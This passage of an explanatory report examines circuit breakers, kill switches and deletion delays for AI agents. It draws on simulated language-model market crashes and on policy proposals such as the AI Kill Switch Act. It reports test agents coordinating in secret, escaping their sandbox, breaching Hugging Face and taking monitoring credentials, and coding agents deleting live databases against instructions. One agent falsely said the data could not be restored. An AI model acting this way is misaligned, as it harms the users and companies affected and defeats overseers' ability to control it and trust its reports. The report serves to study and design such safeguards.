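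Such a trigger would also be easy to abuse. In the simulated market, anyone who sold about 600 shares at once could freeze every agent for ten minutes. A real operator would need a higher threshold, or a second signal such as a widening spread, to make abuse more expensive.

Wang and Saxena also checked whether the freeze traps investors when the bad news is true. When the stock's real value fell by 8%, 400 agents without checks pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of that value. The researchers conclude that a halt does not trap investors, but this depends heavily on the value traders, who learn the new value immediately and never run out of money. Real buyers may need hours to work out what a company is worth after bad news, and its value may fall again while the agents can't sell.

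### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If agents made independent mistakes, one agent's mistaken sale would often offset another's mistaken purchase. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' mistakes cancel out this way. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios, removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and value, and measured how similar the rest was across models.

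If N agents each have leftover trading with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as the number of agents grows. The researchers estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and 0.010 for the second term. A hundred agents would therefore still have a variance of about 0.010, compared with 0.0002 if they were independent.

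Pairs of more capable models were more alike, and having the same developer made no significant difference. The evidence for a link with capability is limited because all 21 pairs came from the same seven models, so they were not independent. But the results suggest that an operator can't assume two models will make different mistakes just because different companies built them.

Wang and Saxena's results are more mixed, because combining models helps only against mistakes that some of them don't make. All three of their models usually sold on the SEC headline, so with 200 agents, a population divided equally among the models crashed as often as one made up only of DeepSeek agents. But in the outside crash, the mixed population limited the fall to 12.8% instead of 17.3%, because Luna agents did not sell when prices fell.

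Giving the agents different instructions also had mixed results. With 200 DeepSeek agents divided among five investor types, including a long-term saver and a day trader, the headline caused a crash in only 4% of runs, but with 400 agents the market still crashed every time. Another of the five types was a momentum trader, which sells when prices fall. Luna agents divided among the same types turned the sell program into a flash crash in every run, which Luna agents with the original instructions had never done.

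Language-model traders do not always make a market less stable. Ross and colleagues also ran simulations in which the agents received an estimate of the stock's value. When the estimate was accurate, prices stayed closer to true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. In another test, every agent also received eight comments each round claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and value rose to five to seven times the baseline.

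That test was extreme because every comment told the agents to use the lower value. The researchers ran each setting only three times. Even so, the contrast helps explain Wang and Saxena's result. Their agents saw prices and news but had no estimate of what the stock was worth, so they had little reason to buy after a fall.

### How far one simulated market can be trusted

Wang and Saxena's paper is a preprint, and they chose both the market's settings and the checks' thresholds. They varied many of these settings. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a crash in every run of all but one variation. In that one, each agent had its own decision cycle of 60 to 600 seconds, which spread the orders out, and only 13% of runs crashed. With 600 agents, 97% did. This variation is probably the most realistic, because real agents don't share a clock, so the counts of 200 or 300 agents are likely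 to be too low.

The researchers also describe a thinly traded stock, where selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. When they made the market five times deeper, crashing it in every run took 1,500 agents, which they estimate is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. Those accounts would all have to hold the same stock and make the same decision, which is plausible for a popular stock but unlikely for most.

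The agents were much simpler than real products. They followed fixed probabilities based on nine answers for each market state, and in some settings a different sample of answers could have changed the result completely. For 800 Gemini agents, the estimated share of sell-program runs that ended in a flash crash ranged from 0% to 100%. The result for the headline test was much steadier. When Luna made live decisions for each agent in the ten minutes after the headline, 200 agents crashed the market in 9 of 10 runs, the same as with the fixed probabilities.

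The models in the original test also couldn't look for a second source. A real agent with a search tool might find that no other outlet had reported the investigation, or it might find copies of the false report and sell with more confidence.

Central banks are building their own simulation. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, will work with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to compare asset managers based on language models with ones that follow fixed rules. The project's aims, listed on a BIS poster, include finding what makes agents act alike and whether they amplify stress. The work was still under way when BIS last updated the project page in June 2026, and the page gave no results.

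The Bank of England told Parliament in April that its tests of AI risks would focus on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In June its deputy governor, Breeden, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms still appeared to use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

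## AI agents that did damage outside markets, 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, through thousands of small actions over several days. In each of two earlier incidents, in July 2025 and April 2026, a single coding agent deleted a company's live database. A trigger based on the number of messages between agents might have stopped the OpenAI agents two days before they reached Hugging Face, but it would not have reacted to either deletion.

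### Eight days from harm to alarm

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. It ran the agents in closed environments that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. But many agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software. Some reached the internet and broke into other companies' systems to look for information that would help them pass the test.

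METR, a research organization that tests AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The times below are in UTC and come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
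| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test. They decide not to stop it. |
| 4 to 7 July | The agents' activity overloads the software service. OpenAI takes it offline, rebuilds it and restarts its security tests. |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents begin exchanging messages on the rebuilt service. |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run commands on the first outside system. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first internal data from Hugging Face. |
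| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the test. |

Hugging Face noticed the attack and ended it without OpenAI's help. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was safe. The alert on 19 July was about later activity inside OpenAI. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when they found they were investigating the same stolen credentials.

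The times given for OpenAI's response come from OpenAI's own account, because METR did not examine it. METR's counts are approximate. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, even though some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

### A halt that ended too early

OpenAI halted its tests before any outside company suffered harm. When the software service failed late on 4 July, the outage acted as an accidental circuit breaker, triggered by message traffic. Staff investigated, fixed a weakness and paused some tests. They restarted the security tests on 7 July, and the agents were exchanging messages again a day later.

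The staff had fixed a technical flaw, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand that the agents were working together. A paused market can recover if new buyers arrive, but after OpenAI's pause the same kind of agent returned to the same kind of test. OpenAI therefore needed better information to restart than it had needed to stop.

OpenAI had an even earlier chance to stop the test after the alert of 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. A kill switch would not have helped on 27 June, because the people who could have stopped the test saw no need to.

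### Would a message count have worked?

According to METR, the main exchange of messages began at about 11 pm on 8 July, and 53 agents posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours. A trigger set at 1,000 messages would have fired by about 2 am on 9 July, more than six hours before the agents entered the first outside system and two days before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the software service, so it could also have blocked the messages there.

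But nobody was counting messages, and a count of all traffic on the service would have been much less useful. METR examined a copy of the part of the service where most messages appeared. The copy held about 20 million entries from the two weeks after the rebuild, including about 1.2 million messages or pieces of files. From a first look at a sample of the rest, METR judged that fewer than 5% came from ordinary use, which is at most about 940,000 entries, or an average of 2,800 an hour. The first messages arrived at about 400 an hour, few enough to go unnoticed in traffic of that size.

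The figure of 2,800 is a rough ceiling, not a measurement of normal traffic. Neither report gives hourly counts from a period without misuse, so the published figures are not enough to calculate how many false halts a given threshold would have caused. A period without misuse may be hard to find, since agents had used an earlier version of the service for messages since May. A threshold based on recent traffic would also have risen with the agents' own activity.

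A better trigger would halt the tests only after several suspected messages. Suppose software checks every new entry and mistakes one ordinary entry in 10,000 for a message between agents. At 2,800 entries an hour, halting after a single suspected message would cause six or seven false halts a day. If the threshold were 100 suspected messages in an hour, false halts would be extremely rare as long as the mistakes were independent, and the real messages would still have easily exceeded the threshold.

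This trigger could be so sensitive because OpenAI did not intend these agents to communicate, so the normal number of messages was zero. False halts would also have done little harm, since stopping a test mostly delays a measurement. But the trigger would work only if the software could recognize messages in a form that staff had not seen before, which is the hardest part.

A cap on each agent would probably have done much less. The 70,000 messages and files come to about 58 for each agent over five days. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, which is also a low average, about 24 for each of the 700 agents. Some agents were far more active than average. Agents also split each shared file into hundreds or thousands of entries, so a cap on each agent's entries might have caught those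 that posted files. But the service would have had to tell the agents apart to apply it, and many of them used the same login until early July.

### Stopping some agents, then all of them

At about 1:30 am on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but it suspects that an outside process ended their runs. By early that morning, all 11 agents that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone.

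The attack slowed sharply, but OpenAI's timeline shows the remaining agents copying private source code from Hugging Face about 23 hours later. By then the agents had shared the credentials and methods they needed, so those still running could continue without the coordinators. An operator that shuts down only the most active agents may leave others running that can finish the attack.

OpenAI's shutdown took ten days. It began to stop the test on 19 July and blocked all new runs by 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models mainly responsible. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family that staff had found still running. OpenAI is now building a tool to find and stop tests by type of work, agent or task. Trading firms in the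 EU must have a similar ability to cancel a single algorithm's orders.

On 19 July, agents obtained credentials for the security tool that OpenAI used to monitor its systems. The trading cases have no close equivalent. Knight's router, for example, could not attack the exchange's own software. Even if no agent used the credentials, the operator has to keep the controls for stopping agents out of the agents' reach.

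### A pause unless staff can rule out danger

OpenAI has since changed what staff should do after an alert. New monitoring software examines the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, and OpenAI wants it to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the staff on call cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

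Staff let the test continue on 27 June because they saw no need to stop it, but the new rule would require them to stop it unless they could show that the alert was false.

The rule could also have limited the damage on 19 July, when five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stop. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. A pause within an hour of the alert could have prevented this if it had covered every run of the test, not only the one that caused the alert.

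An hour would have been too long on 11 July. The agents obtained the first data from Hugging Face, and within 26 minutes one of them had posted the company's credentials for the others to use. The rule would therefore have protected Hugging Face only if an alert had come before the break-in.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this attack, and it does not report the rate of false alarms. The agents had entered the first outside system 44 hours before they obtained data from Hugging Face, so an alert one day before the breach would have come too late for that system's owner.

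### One permitted command

Replit sells a coding agent that builds apps from written instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using it during a "code freeze", when it should have changed nothing. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands on live business data after its database searches came back empty. It had also kept making unauthorized code changes despite 11 warnings in capital letters.

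The agent had permission to run these commands, so the database carried them out. The table gives untested inferences about how market-style checks would have handled a single command of this kind.

| Check | Likely effect | Who could have applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Order throttle | None, because one command is far below any useful cap | The host of the database |
| Halt after a sudden change | Triggers when the app starts to fail, after the data is gone | The host or the app's owner |
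| Kill switch | Too late, unless someone is already watching | The company that runs the agent |
| Hard block | Prevents the deletion if it can tell live data from test data | The host of the database |
| Delay before deletion | Leaves time to cancel | The host of the database |

Replit ran both the agent and the database, so it could have added a hard block on deleting data. But SaaStr's app used the same database for development and live data. An agent that builds an app may clear its test data many times a day, and a simple block can't distinguish that from deleting live data in the same database. If the block had let users approve deletions, they would soon have learned to approve every request.

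Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced on 20 July that the company would automatically separate development data from live data, TechTarget reports. Fortune (2025) also lists a better way to restore earlier versions and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the app. Replit's current documentation says a published app gets its own live database, separate from the one for development. An agent with access only to the development database therefore cannot delete the data that customers depend on.

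The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. LatestLY quotes a post in which he says the rollback worked. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently. Information about backups should therefore come from the host's own records, not from the agent that deleted the data.

### PocketOS and the missing 48 hours

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the case in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, made by Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and the backups stored with it in a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS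 was out of service for 30 hours.

Railway already had a delay that could have prevented the loss. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's own account by Abdelwahab, explains that anyone who deleted a database on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind. The website also made people confirm the deletion, but a program that sent the same instruction through Railway's API deleted the data at once. The agent found a login token on the user's computer and used the API.

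Railway had reason to expect this kind of accident. On 13 April a customer deleted the wrong database through the API and asked for help in a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost*. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour delay applied only to deletions made on the website. The customer describes the deletion as their own mistake and mentions no AI agent, so the same delay on API deletions would have protected people too.

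PocketOS was luckier, because Railway recovered its data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane announcing the recovery on 27 April. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, but he does not say whether it used them for PocketOS. A company can still be offline while its host restores a backup, whereas a delayed deletion gives the owner time to cancel before the data is removed.

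After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab adds that the token gave the agent access to the customer's whole account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single project. A project token would have set a hard limit enforced outside the agent, but it would have helped only if the live database was in a different project.

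### How long a deletion should wait

A delay before a deletion becomes permanent works only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a database at 6 pm on Friday and staff return at 9 am on Monday, they discover the loss after 63 hours, 15 hours too late for a 48-hour delay. A company whose customers depend on the database all weekend would hear about the loss much sooner. If an agent deletes an archive that staff open once a year, even a month's delay may not be enough, so the company also needs a backup that it keeps for longer.

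Railway e-mails the owner a link to restore the data, so the owner is more likely to notice the deletion in time. The API was less clear. In a later support thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a user deleted a storage volume and was told that the deletion had succeeded, but the volume still appeared in the list. The user assumed the command had failed and kept repeating it. Railway explained that the volume was still in its 48-hour waiting period, and the user suggested that the message say so.

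An AI agent might make the same mistake with worse results. If it concludes that a deletion has failed, it may try to remove the data another way, such as by erasing the records in the database. Railway's 48-hour window applies to deleting the whole storage volume and may not protect against commands that erase the records within it, like those Replit's agent ran. To recover from such commands, the owner needs an earlier copy of the data that the agent has no permission to change.

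The delay costs very little. The user's volume held about 116 megabytes and cost roughly 2 cents a month to store, so storing it for two extra days would cost about a tenth of a cent.

In the Hugging Face case, the agents mainly copied data, so a delay before deletion or a backup would not have helped much. The company could replace its stolen passwords but had no way to make the copied source code private again.

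## Proposals for circuit breakers and delays for AI agents

After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, politicians in Washington and California called for giving officials the power to shut down a dangerous AI model. Researchers had already proposed automatic halts for groups of agents and small fees on their messages. By mid-November 2026, none of these proposals had become law. The researchers' automatic checks have no thresholds yet. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, sets exact thresholds but leaves the decision to order a shutdown to a government official.

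### Halts in a marketplace of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper from Google DeepMind, consider a future in which large numbers of agents buy services from one another. Together, such agents might do things that none of them could do alone. The researchers propose keeping them in a controlled marketplace, where every connection to the outside world passes through a monitored gate. A circuit breaker would protect the marketplace:

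- **Trigger:** software watches for a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of the computing power, or agents creating new tools unusually fast.
- **Action:** the marketplace first raises fees or limits requests for the agents that caused the alarm. In the worst case it pauses everything except essential activity.
- **Operator:** the software acts at once and passes the problem to analysts.
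- **Restart:** full activity resumes after someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

This restart rule is stricter than a stock exchange's. After a limit up-limit down pause, a stock can reopen in five minutes even if nobody knows why its price moved. OpenAI's premature restart of its security tests supports the stricter rule. But specialists were still arguing about the cause of the flash crash years later, so a marketplace that waits for a full explanation could stay closed for a long time. It may have to reopen with only a rough classification of the cause, such as a fault, an attack or a busy day.

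Stopping an agent also may not stop the work it has delegated. If an agent hires four others and each of those hires four more, stopping the original agent leaves 20 still running. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the marketplace to track delegated work so that overseers can stop all of it.

### A fee for each message

An agent can send a message for almost nothing, so it can haggle thousands of times over one purchase or query a service without pause. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a micro-tax on interactions between agents, modelled on proposed financial transaction taxes meant to discourage very fast trading.

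At a tax of a tenth of a cent per message, a shopping agent that exchanges 50 messages pays 5 cents, while one that sends 10 million pays $10,000. Nobody has to decide which messages are abusive. But OpenAI's agents would have owed only $70 for the 70,000 messages and files they exchanged. A tax of this size discourages floods of messages but does little to stop small numbers of harmful ones. It also works only if somebody who pays it can change what the agent does.

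The researchers acknowledge that micro-taxes have downsides. One likely downside is that an agent pays more if it asks a second agent to check its work. Bid-ask spreads also widened after Canada began charging traders for messages.

A more specific version would charge agents for adding information to a shared database, because many nearly identical entries make searches slower and less accurate for everyone. The fee would depend on how closely a new entry resembles verified ones, so it would be high for an entry that is 95% redundant and very low for a new fact. Such a fee could discourage useful confirmation, because a second, independent report of a fault looks much like the first. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, waiting for a second source prevented the crash that a false headline otherwise caused. The DeepMind researchers accept that repetition is sometimes desirable and that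 each use would need its own measure of value.

### Time to cancel a transaction

A marketplace could also require a clearance period, a set time that must pass before a transaction becomes final, so that the operator can still cancel recent transactions after a circuit breaker triggers. Suppose faulty agents make 200 mistaken payments a minute, averaging $50 each, and the operator takes 20 minutes to notice. By then the agents have made 4,000 payments worth $200,000. With a 30-minute clearance period, the operator can cancel all of them instead of having to ask thousands of recipients for the money back.

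The delays add up when one agent's work depends on another's. If a job has five steps and each payment must clear before the next step begins, the job takes at least two and a half hours. If the agents don't wait, canceling one payment may leave another agent's owner unpaid for finished work. Exchanges created the same problem when they canceled trades after the flash crash.

Exchanges could also slow orders down. *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024) describes a proposal by the economist Albert Kyle in which a trader would state the total number of shares and the maximum speed of the trade, and the exchange would fill the order gradually. A fixed maximum would have kept the large seller's program from speeding up on 6 May 2010, although a trader in a hurry could still set a high maximum.

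### Guardrails for AI traders

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails that would limit or stop trading everywhere "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She compared these guardrails to circuit breakers and kill switches but did not propose a trigger or a restart rule. Project Logos, the central banks' simulation, could help answer her question.

Stock exchanges can already halt a falling market, whatever the cause. A guardrail that stopped only AI agents, like the order freeze in Wang and Saxena's simulation, would leave other traders free to buy. But brokers and exchanges would need to know which orders came from agents, and a firm could avoid the freeze by mislabelling its orders.

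Regulators would also benefit from knowing in advance how many firms rely on the same model. Gary Gensler warned in 2023, when he chaired the SEC, that widespread reliance on one model or one source of data could cause a financial crisis. Frazier reports two ideas for detecting such reliance. The International Monetary Fund wants lightly regulated firms, such as investment funds, to disclose information about their use of AI. Andrew Lo, an economist at MIT, suggests that large institutions share their activities in encrypted form, so that a regulator sees the overall pattern but not who is doing what. Lo's system could show that many firms were making the same bet, but not whether their models would all react to bad news in the same way.

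The economist Tyler Cowen expects competition to solve the problem, because more models should mean more variety in how firms trade. The evidence so far gives this limited support, since the seven models Ross and colleagues tested tended to make similar mistakes, whichever company had built them.

### A federal shutdown order

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. It covers companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down.

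The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after determining that at least one of the following had happened outside structured testing:

- The system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
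- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The action must be proportionate to the incident. The bill requires the department, when it writes the rules, to consider milder steps than a shutdown, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

The bill does not specify when an order ends. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary then has five days to respond, and no response counts as a refusal. This process could take a week, far longer than the 15-minute halts that US stock markets used in March 2020. The company can also go to a federal appeals court.

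The list of incidents is too narrow in one respect, because OpenAI could have argued that the exception for structured testing covered the Hugging Face attack, which grew out of a test. An official could have replied that a test ends when the agents leave the controlled environment. The bill's definition of red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, requires such an environment, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". The list is also too broad, because it sets no minimum amount of harm for a loss-of-control scenario. An agent that deleted one customer's database against instructions might qualify if an official thought the setting was "high-stakes".

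The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The timing may explain why the bill deals poorly with an escape from a test. It also weakens the criticism in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill may be a knee-jerk reaction to one incident.

A company that ignored an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company with annual revenue above $7.3 billion takes in more than $20 million a day, so the fine alone might not make the largest companies comply. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court.

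### California's plan to act before the harm

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. In September 2026 he asked state officials and outside experts to reconsider the idea, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November.

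The report recommends letting officials issue an order before the damage happens. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they could do so when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger has passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the company could ask a court to suspend it. The state's emergency office would investigate afterwards and update its safety guidance.

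The company would have the first chance to contain the problem. The state's power would apply when a company refused to act, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that companies would prepare shutdown plans with their cloud providers, and independent specialists would test the plans regularly. The tests would check whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. They would go further than Knight Capital's compliance review, which mostly listed the firm's controls.

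The table compares the main proposals for halting AI agents or models.

| Proposal | Trigger | Action | Who acts | When activity resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | Unusual growth in transactions, computing use or new tools | Higher fees or request limits, then a general pause | Marketplace software, then analysts | After analysts classify the problem and contain it if necessary |
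| Breeden | Market meltdown caused by faulty AI models | Limit or stop trading across the market | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI Kill Switch Act | One of the listed incidents has happened | Any proportionate step, up to a shutdown | Secretary of homeland security | No set point |
| California's report | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing human control | Least restrictive measure that removes the threat | State officials | When the imminent danger has passed |

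### What was in force by late 2026

The strictest rules already in force apply to agents that trade. The US Market Access Rule, the EU's rule on kill switches and the US price bands cover a language model's orders like any others.

No comparable rules require automatic checks on agents in general, in the places where lawmakers and regulators have recently considered them:

| Place or body | In force | Proposed or under discussion |
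|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Export controls, which the Commerce Department used against two AI models in June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act and other shutdown bills |
| California | Duty to report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Emergency shutdown orders, and reports within 48 hours |
| United Kingdom | Existing financial rules, which also cover firms that use AI | Treasury consultation on payments made by AI agents |
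| Financial Stability Board | Nothing binding on AI agents | Consultation on sound practices for adopting AI, opened on 10 June 2026 |

The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators from different countries and has no power to make law. In September, California's governor signed two laws on independent testing and AI auditors, but neither gives the state shutdown powers. From 7 December, state legislators can introduce bills based on the November report.

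*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from a Georgetown University research centre, links to two bills that compete with the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress: S. 5417 in the Senate and another House bill from Representative Kean. The UK government has rejected calls for a kill switch, Hale (2026) reported in September in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

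The SEC's best-known proposal on AI, from July 2023, was that brokers and advisers should remove conflicts of interest when they use predictive software with investors. It did not include a trading halt, and by November 2024 Frazier described it as on the back burner.

### No common measure of danger

A stock exchange can base its circuit breaker on a fall in price, which it can calculate to the cent. The DeepMind paper suggests counting AI agents' transactions, but a rise in transactions can be harmless. If a marketplace normally handles 1,000 transactions a minute and pauses at 10,000, a rush for concert tickets could pause it, while a few agents stealing data would stay far below the limit. Agents might also learn to stay just under the limit, so Tomašev and colleagues want the marketplace to hide and vary its thresholds.

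This is a good argument against a single breaker for all AI agents, but a much weaker one against checks on particular services. A payment company can measure disputed payments, a database host can count deletions, and an AI developer can count messages between test agents that should not be communicating. A breaker triggered by any one of these numbers could stop one kind of damage, even though none of them measures danger in general.

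Services could later combine their signals. If a payment company, a cloud provider and an e-mail service all saw unusual activity from the same owner's agents within an hour, that would be stronger evidence than any one alarm. The services would need a shared way to identify the owner. In the DeepMind proposal, every agent, including those created by other agents, has a digital identity tied to a verified person or company.

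### Agents outside the operator's reach

Reid and colleagues' report for the Australian government sorts systems of agents by who governs them. A company can stop all its own agents. Companies that share a platform depend on rules they have agreed on. The open internet has no central authority, so controls there depend on public infrastructure and collective action. The DeepMind circuit breaker suits a shared platform but would not apply to agents that operate elsewhere. The marketplace also cannot be closed off completely, because agents are worth paying for only if they can affect the outside world.

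The AI Kill Switch Act uses a different control point, the company that runs the model. Many agents send a request to that company before every step, so the company can stop them even when they are working on someone else's website. But a program that an agent has already written and started can keep running after the company cuts off access to the model, and so can an agent that uses a downloaded model on its owner's computer. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to stop.

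Downloadable models also limit how long a shutdown order would be useful. Breeden puts them only four to eight months behind the best closed models. Shutting down a closed model could stop an attack in progress, but within a year someone might be able to repeat it with a downloadable model, which no company can switch off.

Other businesses can sometimes act when the developer can't. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a network operator can block an internet address, and a data centre can disconnect a single chip or the whole building. An official who issues an order must therefore find out where the incident comes from, who can cut off the source and how to contact them. This takes time in an emergency, so at least the contact list should exist beforehand.

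### Damage from the shutdown itself

A shutdown can do as much harm as the incident that prompted it. Suppose 100,000 businesses use a model and each loses $500 a day without it. Together they would lose $100 million in two days, the level of loss that would count as a serious incident under the AI Kill Switch Act.

Feldgoise and colleagues recommend looking for the least disruptive step that will end an incident. If one customer's agent is attacking a bank, the AI company can suspend that account without interrupting anyone else's service, but only if it can identify the account. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).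 European trading firms can more easily stop one customer because they must know who is behind each order.

An agent that verifies each step is slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, so customers may choose the less careful one. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents will command higher prices. That may work where customers can see the difference or insurers require a certificate, but someone who wants the last seat on a flight has little reason to pay for a slower agent. A delay that applies to every agent on a platform is more reliable, because no agent gains an advantage by skipping it, though customers could still move to a platform with no delay.

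Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, told Reason that mandatory kill switches could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do only the legal minimum. Knight's list of controls shows that this can happen. The risk is a better argument for realistic tests, like those in California's plan, than for no requirement.

### Responses as fast as the agents

A government order would come too late for many incidents. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence before acting. Deleting PocketOS's database took a single request, and even in the slower attack on Hugging Face, agents were sharing stolen credentials within half an hour of the first theft.

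Tomašev and colleagues suggest that some automated overseers may need permission to stop agents without waiting for a person. Breeden thinks central banks should use AI to monitor the financial system, perhaps with a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of how the system's participants affect one another. But an early warning does not help much if officials still need a day to agree on a response, so they would need to decide beforehand what the software may do on its own.

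Automated overseers can make mistakes, and attackers can take them over. The DeepMind paper warns that people or AI systems could capture the central controls of an agent marketplace, then disable them or use them as a weapon. OpenAI's agents had already obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool. Limiting what the overseer can do reduces this danger. For example, software might be allowed to pause one account for ten minutes on its own, while only people could extend the pause or shut down a model.

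### Who may give the order

The dispute over shutdown powers is partly about whether to trust whoever holds them. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is dangerously unclear "who pulls the trigger, what it shuts off, and when it's justified". Thierer thinks officials are more likely to misuse a power like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act than to stop an attack with it.

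The bill names the official, lists the possible actions and defines the incidents. Its safeguards mostly apply after the shutdown. The secretary must report each order to Congress, and a court can review it, but by then the model may have been off for days. California's plan would let a company challenge an order more quickly by asking for a temporary injunction. Neither plan requires a judge to approve an order first. Such a requirement would be impractical in a real emergency but reasonable for a shutdown that lasts more than a few days.

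Export controls already give the federal government much of this power. In an article summarised by Small Wars Journal, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that the June order against Anthropic exposed the lack of a coherent legal standard for using that power against AI models. Even if a shutdown bill were voted down, officials could therefore still shut down a model through export controls, which have no list of incidents that justify a shutdown.
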